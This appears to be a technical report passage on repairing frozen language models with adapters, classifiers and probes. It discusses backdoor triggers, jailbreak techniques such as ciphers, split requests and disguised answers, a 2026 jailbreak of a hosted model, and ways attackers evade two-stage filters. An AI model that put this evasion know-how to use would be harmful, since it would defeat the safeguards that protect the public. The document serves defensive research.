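The adapter is small because A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The adapter can therefore respond to only 16 features of its input, which limits how complicated a change it can make. That may be enough to change refusal behaviour, which Arditi and colleagues traced to a single direction in a model's activations.

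On an ordinary processor, engineers can multiply A by B in advance and add the result to W, so the adapter needs no extra computation when the model runs. They can't do this when W is in read-only memory. The chip designed by Guan and colleagues therefore calculates XW first, runs the adapter through the same circuits, and adds the two results.

An adapter kept separate in this way can slow a model more than its size suggests. Arif and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter for Llama 2 7B, with 40 million numbers, on the same toxicity examples as their prefix. The adapter reduced toxicity by 73% and added 24% to the running time, while the prefix reduced toxicity by 69% and added 2.5%. A rank-1 adapter had only 2.5 million numbers but still added 22.5%. Most of the delay presumably came from the extra steps in each layer, not from the amount of arithmetic. A chip with circuits designed for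 adapters could avoid much of this delay.

### Adapters on read-only chips

In *BitROM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated a chip that holds its weights in read-only memory, each weight being −1, 0 or +1. They fitted rank-16 adapters to four Falcon3 models with one to ten billion weights. The adapters were 0.22% to 0.30% of the models' size and used 6 bits per number. For the seven-billion-weight model, they took up roughly 12 megabytes of writable memory. The adapters added 0.7% to the number of operations in the parts of the model they were attached to.

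The adapters improved the models' scores on every task, though from a low starting point. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the share of the seven-billion-weight model's answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 3.80% to 12.13%. Its score on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers rose from 32.52 to 40.84.

The adapter's placement mattered more than its size. The researchers got these results by adapting three of the seven weight matrices in each layer. Adapting the other four took more memory (0.37% of the model's size) but raised the share of exact answers only to 3.87%. Adapting all seven raised it to 13.61%.

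Other designs divide the memory in a similar way. *ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines 1.86 gigabytes of read-only memory for the weights with 288 megabytes of SRAM for adapters and the conversation. The SRAM can hold rank-64 adapters and about 4,000 tokens. Raising the adapter rank from 16 to 64 added less than 5% to the time the chip needed to process a prompt. *PRIMAL* (2026) puts the base weights in memory that the operator writes once, and the adapters in SRAM because users will want to swap them often. Kumaresan's Orion does something comparable on hardware people already own. Apple's Neural Engine builds a model's weights into a compiled program, but Orion supplies the adapter as an input, so a user can change it without recompiling the program.

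These studies deal with speed, memory and ordinary tasks. Guan and colleagues, for example, measured how much time, chip area and power adapters use, but not how well they correct a model's errors. Nobody seems to have published a test of an adapter as a security patch on read-only hardware.

Results from ordinary processors are somewhat encouraging. Gao and colleagues repaired their backdoored models with a rank-32 adapter, using 300 training examples and a single report of the model misbehaving. In all 20 cases on Llama 3.1 8B, the secret phrase then worked on at most 5% of harmful requests. It would be better to train an adapter for the HC1 on the chip's compressed weights, since one trained on the published weights might not fit exactly. This seems feasible, because Arif and colleagues' prefixes against harmful requests worked on models rounded to 4 bits.

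### What a patch misses and what it breaks

A patch may cover only the attacks in its training examples. When Gao and colleagues trained their adapter to refuse harmful requests but left out examples containing the secret phrase, the phrase still worked 88% to 96% of the time. To make examples with the phrase, they had to find it in the reported conversation by measuring which tokens most affected the unsafe answer.

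The researchers also tested attackers who knew how the repair worked. These attackers moved the phrase around, broke it up with symbols or replaced it with a described scenario, but their attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time after patching. When the attackers planted two triggers, one round of patching could leave the second active, so the researchers patched the model again.

A patch can also make a model refuse too much. Gao and colleagues normally trained the adapter to refuse harmful requests while keeping the model's other answers close to the original's. When they dropped the second requirement, the adapter still removed the backdoor, but the model's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from about 93% to 49%, no better than guessing.

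Damage of this kind is easy to miss if it affects only requests that resemble the attack. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) designed a test for it. They collected harmful prompts that particular models had answered, then wrote 29 variations of each. Nineteen were still harmful, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. Ten were harmless but shared the original's structure or its alarming words. A good patch should make the model refuse the harmful variations and answer the harmless ones.

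The researchers tested four methods of activation steering, which adjusts a model's activations as it runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, a method called CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts from 31.2% to 81.5%, but it also lowered the share of harmless prompts that the model answered from 97.1% to 70.8%. The model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, barely changed, from 68.28% to 68.21%. With AST, the least selective method, the model answered fewer than half of the harmless prompts.

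The figures from Canesse and colleagues show that a steady MMLU score is weak evidence that a repair did no other harm. The team did not test prefixes or adapters, so the figures don't show how much harm those would do. Arif and colleagues used MMLU to check their toxicity prefixes. Llama 2 and Llama 3 lost less than one point, but a third model, Aya 23, fell from 49.4% to 44.0%, and its score on questions about computer security dropped from 66% to 52%.

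### Several patches at once

The owner of a frozen model will discover flaws over several years and may want to add a patch for each. Arif and colleagues call their prefixes stackable, but their results are discouraging. They patched Llama 2 7B against toxic text, then gender bias, then harmful requests, and measured how much of each repair remained.

| Patches | Prompts producing toxic text | Harmful requests handled safely |
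|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% |
| Toxicity prefix only | 43% | Not reported |
| One prefix, trained on each problem in turn | 85% | 94% |
| Three prefixes, placed end to end | 93% | 100% |
| Three prefixes, averaged into one | 99% | 8% |

The newest repair worked, but it largely undid the first. Averaging the prefixes removed nearly all the benefit. Mixing old training examples in with the new ones did little to protect the first repair. In an experiment with only two problems, the share of prompts that produced toxic text rose to 58% with or without the old examples, although including them kept the text more fluent.

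An operator could instead train a new patch from scratch on every flaw found so far, but would have to keep all the old examples and repeat all the old tests each time. Canesse and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison, and they leave the combined effect of many repairs to future work.

### Harmful and tampered adapters

An adapter installed for an ordinary purpose can weaken a model's refusals, as other fine-tuning can. *CSULoRA* (2026) describes how to correct a finished adapter without retraining it. The method compares the model's weights from before and after safety training to estimate which changes matter for safety, then adjusts the adapter so that it interferes less with those changes. The owner of an HC1 could do this on an ordinary computer, because Meta has published both versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

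An adapter downloaded from a stranger may contain a backdoor, even if the model underneath is sound. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) describes a repair that restores refusals in such an adapter without knowing the secret phrase that triggers the backdoor. The repair reduced the success of five kinds of backdoor on three models. It requires access to the model's activations, which a sealed device might not provide, but an operator could check the adapter on an ordinary copy of the model before installing it.

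An intruder who can write to a chip's adapter memory could erase the safety patch or load an adapter trained to remove refusals, without having to hide anything in a download. A manufacturer could make this harder by having the chip accept only adapters with a valid cryptographic signature. The signature would prove who approved the adapter, but the chip would still load a backdoored one if the operator signed it by mistake.

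## Blocking a jailbreak with a new filter: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A filter can block a jailbreak without any change to the model. Anthropic used one in June 2026, after a jailbreak of its newest model, Claude Fable 5, led the US government to restrict access. Customers could not use the model for 19 days, and Anthropic added the filter, a newly trained classifier, before access resumed.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

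Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 and gave it to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

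Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier then unlocks something in the margin, while the dangerous material stays blocked. For cybersecurity, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any previous launch.

In early data, fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a switch to Opus, though the rate could be much higher among biologists or security engineers. In launch week, even a basic question could trigger the filter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking "What is protein?" and being switched to Opus, the weaker model. Within days, Fable was answering the same question normally.

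Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic wrote that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they did much harm.

### The order of 12 June

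Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The US government learned of the report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. According to *Fable’s Return and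 Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to an AI model.

The shutdown also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access for some of them. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

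### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side on 13 June, writing that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused to do either (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which supports part of this account.

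Anthropic had written the day before that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It disagreed that this justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, and that the same standard would therefore stop nearly all new releases of leading models.

Anthropic then tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Sacks's argument was less about what Amazon had obtained than about what the safeguards were holding back. He regarded Mythos as a cyberweapon, and thought that a way around the safeguards between it and the public had to be serious.

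Anthropic supported its position with named models and specific tasks, though it ran the comparison itself. Its description of the episode as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is harder to accept, because Amazon's researchers had obtained exploit code. The code may have been trivial, but a list Anthropic published after Fable's return includes exploit development among the high-risk uses that the classifiers are supposed to block.

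Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak's rating depends on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's finding would rate very low.

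A jailbreak's rating on this scale can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would be rated 0 today, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell. Some jailbreaks of a frozen model may therefore become less dangerous over time, even though they still work just as well.

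### What Anthropic changed

Working with the government, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, tried both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the Center's researchers found them extremely strong, but gives no figures from their tests.

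The 99% applies to one technique. Anthropic gives no rate for reworded or related versions, which attackers would probably try next.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just named as one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. The new classifier therefore does little to stop an attacker from getting the results Amazon got. It is more useful against someone who might use the same technique to get help that only Fable could give.

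Fable 5's weights probably did not change. Anthropic credits the repair entirely to the classifier and neither mentions nor rules out retraining the model. On 30 June it still described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as sharing one underlying model, which would have been false if it had retrained only Fable 5 to refuse these requests. The 18 days between the order and the announcement would also have been little time to fine-tune a leading model and repeat its safety tests.

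After Fable returned, some users reported that it had become worse, particularly at coding. The stricter filter could explain this without any change to the weights, because it sends more of their requests to Opus. Anthropic had warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Training a filter on a single example

Peng, Michael and colleagues had tested this kind of repair in *Rapid Response* (November 2024). They noted that attackers had publicly broken even the best new defences within hours of release, and proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each kind after seeing a few examples.

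The experiment used six kinds of jailbreak, including requests written in cipher and conversations that gradually approach a forbidden topic. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, checked each request before it reached the target.

For each kind of jailbreak, the researchers showed another language model a successful example. They asked it to summarise the strategy and then write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts in all. They fine-tuned the guard model on the results, mixed with ordinary questions, and set its threshold so that it would refuse about as many requests as before.

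With one example of each kind, the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same kinds fell by 99.6% on average. The researchers also tested variants that the guard had not seen, such as Morse code after training it on requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes. Success on these variants fell by 93.6%.

Much of the guard's success came from the generated examples. When the researchers trained it on only the original examples, repeated many times, 12% of the test jailbreaks, including both familiar kinds and new variants, still succeeded. With 1,000 attempts at generating more examples, this fell to about 1.3%. The researchers also had a language model write text patterns to search for, a more sophisticated version of the list of forbidden phrases. These patterns worked well on familiar jailbreaks but much less well on the new variants.

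The researchers had chosen these variants in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep probing a repaired filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew the method might design jailbreaks to exploit it. The repeated testing of GPT-5.6 in 2026 suggests they were right to be cautious, since testers kept finding new jailbreaks after each repair.

The method also depends on somebody noticing the jailbreak in time. Peng and colleagues warn that quick repair may not be enough when a single answer can cause serious harm. Quick repair suits cases where an attacker needs a long series of answers, or where people tend to try a jailbreak on something minor first. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all traffic on the model to be kept for 30 days, partly to help it find new jailbreaks, but Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in this case.

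Refusals of harmless requests barely rose in Peng and colleagues' experiment, but they rose noticeably after Anthropic's repair. This may be because Peng and colleagues measured refusals on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, few of which resemble a jailbreak, while Anthropic had to block a behaviour that closely resembles everyday debugging. As with the patches that Canesse and colleagues tested, the mistakes were likely to affect harmless requests that resembled the attack.

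### What happened to the false alarms

Anthropic dealt with biology first. On 7 August, it announced a new classifier in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, the classifier reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable could now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5.

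The classifier learns from examples based on a written set of rules. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, and consulted experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training examples, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Loosening a filter can take longer than tightening it, because the developer has to make sure that the looser filter lets nothing dangerous through.

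The cybersecurity filter improved with the next model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises users of Claude Code, its coding agent, about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the earlier safeguards on Fable 5. The announcement also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop comes from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 may now look for software vulnerabilities, though it still may not write exploits. The figure therefore overstates how much more accurate the filter has become, because some requests that the old filter blocked on purpose are now allowed. Anthropic says that the biology improvements also apply to Fable 5, but does not say this about the cybersecurity filter.

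Someone who used Fable 5 from June to August therefore saw its behaviour change several times, probably without any change to the weights. This limits what a customer gains from a fixed model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* calls any score taken with the classifiers on "a moving target", because Anthropic can adjust them at any time. Testing without the classifiers would give a steadier score, but it would describe a version that the public cannot use.

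Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Fable scored 55.8% on a coding benchmark called Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Mythos scored 60.9%. When the cybersecurity filter was triggered during Fable's test, Opus 4.8 completed the task, which probably explains much of the gap.

### If the weights had been on other people's computers

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because every copy ran on servers belonging to Anthropic or its cloud partners. If people could have downloaded the weights, the government could have ordered Anthropic to stop distributing them, but thousands of copies might already have been in use. Anthropic could also have published its new classifier, but it could not have made anyone run it.

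An attacker with a downloaded copy of Fable 5 would not have needed Amazon's jailbreak, because they could have left out the classifiers and removed the trained refusals. According to Understanding AI, Fable 5 without its classifiers has the same hacking abilities as Mythos.

If the model had been hardwired, the outcome would have depended on who ran the chips. Anthropic could have switched off chips in its own data centre, trained the same classifier on ordinary processors and restored the service 19 days later, because the repair, as Anthropic describes it, required no new weights. Anthropic would also have needed ordinary processors for Opus 4.8, or a second set of chips with Opus built in.

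Chips in devices that customers had already bought would have been much harder to deal with. A device would have had to be online and able to download updates to receive a filter, and it would have needed enough spare memory and computing power to run it. The government could have ordered a recall, but the jailbreak would have kept working on every device whose owner didn't send it back.

Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, assessors may raise a jailbreak's rating when no repair is likely soon, so the same finding could reasonably count as more serious on a downloaded model than on a hosted one.

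## What a filter costs on a large model: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A filter uses computing power and blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic has published figures on both for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, from early 2025, added almost a quarter to the cost of running the model it protected. The January 2026 version adds about 1%, though on a more expensive model.

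### From written rules to a trained filter

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about which subjects are allowed and which are forbidden. The rules permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, according to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The list of permitted chemistry also includes baking, fireworks and school laboratory work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the post, calls such a list essential for limiting over-refusal.

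A language model without safety training then writes requests on all these subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers vary the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They add ordinary requests collected by contractors and fine-tune smaller language models on the whole set. If a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

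The 2025 system used two of these classifiers: an input classifier that checked the user's text and an output classifier that checked the answer as it appeared. After each token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, the user would have seen harmful information before the cut-off in 1.17% of cases.

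### The first system's costs

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for an early prototype in a test with 183 active participants and more than 3,000 hours of attacks. But the prototype was impractical because it would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the thresholds and switched to a smaller classifier, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks fell from 86% without the filter to 4.4% with it. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was too few to be statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

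The filter added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers based this on Anthropic's prices and 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. Sonnet then cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so an average exchange cost 6.7 cents. The classifiers wrote almost nothing, but between them they read everything the main model read or wrote. Having Haiku read all 19,930 tokens at $0.80 per million added 1.6 cents. The overhead was therefore close to the ratio of Haiku's input price to Sonnet's, which was 27%.

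In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The filter held for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four participants had obtained answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week, which made this a small test of a frozen filter. In normal use it could have updated them in response to attacks.

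### How the 2026 system works

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aimed to fix two general weaknesses that further testing had found in the 2025 design. An attacker could split a harmful request into pieces that each looked innocent, or get the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. Such tricks often made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% under one of these attacks and to 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find versions that do less damage to the answers.

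The researchers first replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found serious flaws less than half as often per attempt, but the filter needed 50% more computation.

To reduce the computation needed, the researchers added a lighter classifier, about a third of the size, to screen every exchange first. It passed about 10% of them to the stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage triggers a second check rather than a refusal, so the researchers could set that stage to flag far more exchanges than a filter could reasonably block.

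In the final version, a linear probe replaces the lighter classifier. The probe uses the main model's activations, which the model calculates anyway. It multiplies each activation by a trained number and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the activations, the w's are the trained numbers, and b is a constant. A high z means the activations resemble those from harmful exchanges. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, computing z takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights would need about eight billion operations per token.

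The probe was harder to train than to run, because it has to score the answer throughout, but each training example has a single label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers avoided this by giving most weight to the tokens the probe scored highest, so a low score on the opening of a harmful exchange carried little penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token wouldn't block an answer.

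On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe alone did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged more harmless scientific requests, however. The final system therefore uses both. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the Haiku classifier, and the system decides by combining their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

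For example, invented scores of 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier combine to give 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the system blocked anything above zero, it would allow this exchange, though the probe alone would have blocked it. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two classifiers agreed more often, including when they were wrong, and pairing them brought only a modest gain.

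### What the filter blocked and what testers found

Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs, with the cost of the older two-classifier design set at 100.

| Filter | Relative computing cost | Serious flaws found per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Light classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
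| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The final system ran on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where a filter's decisions are normally recorded but not enforced. It flagged 0.05% of queries. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than the original system's. That figure compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38-percentage-point increase reported in 2025, which was based on about 19 conversations. In the paper's table, the older design refused 0.073%, so the reduction is closer to a third. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

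Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious flaw, meaning an attack that got at least six of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. It took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got all eight answered.

Finding only one flaw in the final system is not enough to show that it is stronger than the earlier designs. If it were only as strong as the two-stage version without a probe, and flaws turned up at random, testers would still have found at most one about 48% of the time. Even if it were as weak as the older design, they would have done so about 12% of the time. The test does support the narrower claim that using less computing did not make the filter noticeably easier to break.

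Whether testing turns up a universal jailbreak also depends on who does the testing. The paid testers found none in the version without a probe either, but experts outside the programme found at least one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Why the savings do not match

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computing. This is roughly the ratio of 150 to 3.5 in the table, so the comparison is with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four designs. Compared with the older two-classifier design, the reduction is about 29-fold.

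The overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1%, but each figure is relative to the model being guarded, and the two models were different. The 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic gives the 1% for the new filter "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". Opus 4 cost five times as much per token as 3.5 Sonnet. If the 2025 filter had guarded a model at that price, its overhead would have been a little under 5% without any improvement to the filter. Some of the fall may therefore come from the more expensive main model, but it is hard to say how much because Anthropic does not show how it calculated the 1%.

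The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a third model, Sonnet 4.5, so combining the two headline figures mixes filter results from two different models.

### The cost of a two-stage filter

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study of probes at Anthropic, give a simple formula for the average cost of checking an exchange:

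expected cost = c1 + f × c2

Here c1 is the compute used by the first stage, which checks every exchange, c2 is the compute used by the second stage, and f is the share of exchanges sent on to the second stage.

In the version with a light classifier, c1 was about a third of c2 and f was about 10%, so the total was about 0.33 × c2 + 0.10 × c2, or 0.43 × c2. The total in the table is 27.8, which makes c2 about 64 and c1 about 21. The first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of the total. Even if that stage had sent nothing onward, the total would still have been about 21.

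A probe brings c1 close to zero. With 5.5% of exchanges going to the second stage, the formula gives 0.055 × 64 = 3.5, which matches the published figure. These inputs are rounded, and c2 would be nearer 50 if calculated from the paper's separate statement that the newer classifier used a third as much compute as the old one. With either value of c2, the second stage accounts for nearly all the filter's remaining compute.

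The total now depends mainly on f, and therefore on who uses the service. The 5.5% figure came from Claude's general traffic. If a service for biochemists sent half its exchanges to the second stage, the filter's compute would rise to 32 on the same scale, about nine times as much. Those users would also wait longer, because the second check adds a delay.

The 1% overhead depends on the probe reusing calculations the main model has already made, on few exchanges needing the stronger classifier, and on the size of the main model. The Haiku classifier uses the same amount of compute whichever model it guards, so the percentage overhead is higher for a smaller model.

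A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a provider has to train a new one whenever the weights change. The operator of a frozen model would need to retrain the probe only to cover new attacks or correct false alarms.

### Results from Google DeepMind

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found similar savings at another company and in another field. They trained probes to detect when users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The system used the probe's classification when its score was clearly high or low, and otherwise passed the prompt to a language model. When that model was also Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than using Flash on every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

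The study also shows that probes can perform much worse on unfamiliar material. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks inside very long ones. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks, because a few harmful lines barely changed the average. A probe that used the highest score from any short stretch of text missed 3%.

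Harmful requests were harder to catch when another model rewrote them to hide their purpose. That better probe missed 42% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. Anthropic may be right that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its answers, but Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

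False alarms were more common for people with legitimate reasons to ask about hacking. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. For Flash, the figures were 0.3% and 14%. An average such as Anthropic's 0.05% can therefore be much lower than the rate for chemists or biologists. The average also depends on which subjects the filter covers and how cautiously the company sets the thresholds, as the false alarms on Claude Fable 5 showed.

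### Remaining weaknesses

In a two-stage filter, an exchange that the first stage doesn't flag never reaches the second. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may therefore concentrate on the weaker stage, and that good results on old attacks don't show how well a probe will detect attacks designed to evade it. The 1,736 hours of red-teaming partly addressed this for the final system, since the testers attacked it directly.

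Faults in the surrounding software can also let harmful answers through. During the 2025 tests, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but a programming error was letting users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement and recommend testing the whole system, not just the classifier.

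A filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for 11 months Anthropic did not apply its biological weapons classifiers to exchanges with contractors. A low refusal rate and good red-teaming results don't apply to traffic that bypasses the filter.

Monitoring for many kinds of harm takes still more computation and storage. One probe adds very little, but *GateWatch* (2026) notes that each ordinary probe has a full set of weights to store and run, and that its decisions are difficult to interpret. An operator who wants to correct a false alarm cannot easily see what caused it. GateWatch replaces these probes with short logical rules, and its developers tested 1,000 rules running alongside a model at once.

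Anthropic has since added a check that runs after the model has answered and takes little extra compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation it has just had. The intermediate results for the conversation are already in memory, so the model only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens of assessment. On Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

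That rate would be high for a filter that blocks answers, but here a flag can lead to human review instead. Since June 2026 the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other checks missed. Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve with each new model, because the model that answers also makes the assessments. A frozen model's assessments would not improve this way, but its operator could still replace a separate classifier with a better one.

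## What a filter costs on a small, fast model

Anthropic reported that its filter cost 1% as much to run as a large, expensive model. A filter can cost as much to run as a small model, and far more than a model on a chip like the HC1.

### The ratio of filter to model

A language model uses nearly all its weights on every token, so the computing it needs is roughly its number of weights times the number of tokens. A guard model is itself a language model and follows the same rule. The share it adds is therefore:

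added share = (guard's weights × tokens it reads) ÷ (main model's weights × tokens it reads or writes)

A guard with eight billion weights that reads a 200-token question and a 300-token answer doubles the computing if the main model is the same size, and adds 2% if the main model has 400 billion weights. If the guard checks the question first and then reads it again with the answer, it reads 700 tokens instead of 500, and the added computing rises to 140% and 2.8% respectively. The percentage would be higher for large models that use only part of their weights for each token.

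Measured timings fit the formula well. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) timed guards that make a new decision after every token of an answer. Their largest guard, with eight billion weights, took 9.5 milliseconds per decision. That was 97% of the time an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 took to write a token, and 10% of the time the 70-billion-weight version took. The formula predicts 100% and 11%.

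The formula assumes that the guard and the main model run on the same kind of hardware. A guard on an ordinary processor does not benefit from the HC1's hardwired weights, so its arithmetic takes longer and costs more, even if both models do the same amount.

### What happens to the speed advantage

This illustrative example compares Nvidia's H200 processor, at 230 tokens per second, with the HC1, at 17,000, and assumes that a filter adds 100 milliseconds to either.

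| | H200 | HC1 | HC1's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300-token answer | 1.30 s | 0.018 s | 74-fold |
| The same answer with a filter | 1.40 s | 0.118 s | 12-fold |

The filter accounts for 7% of the wait on the H200 and 85% on the HC1. A chip faster than the HC1 would hardly help, because even if it wrote the answer instantly, the user would still wait 100 milliseconds for the filter. The speedup over the H200 could therefore never exceed 14-fold. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

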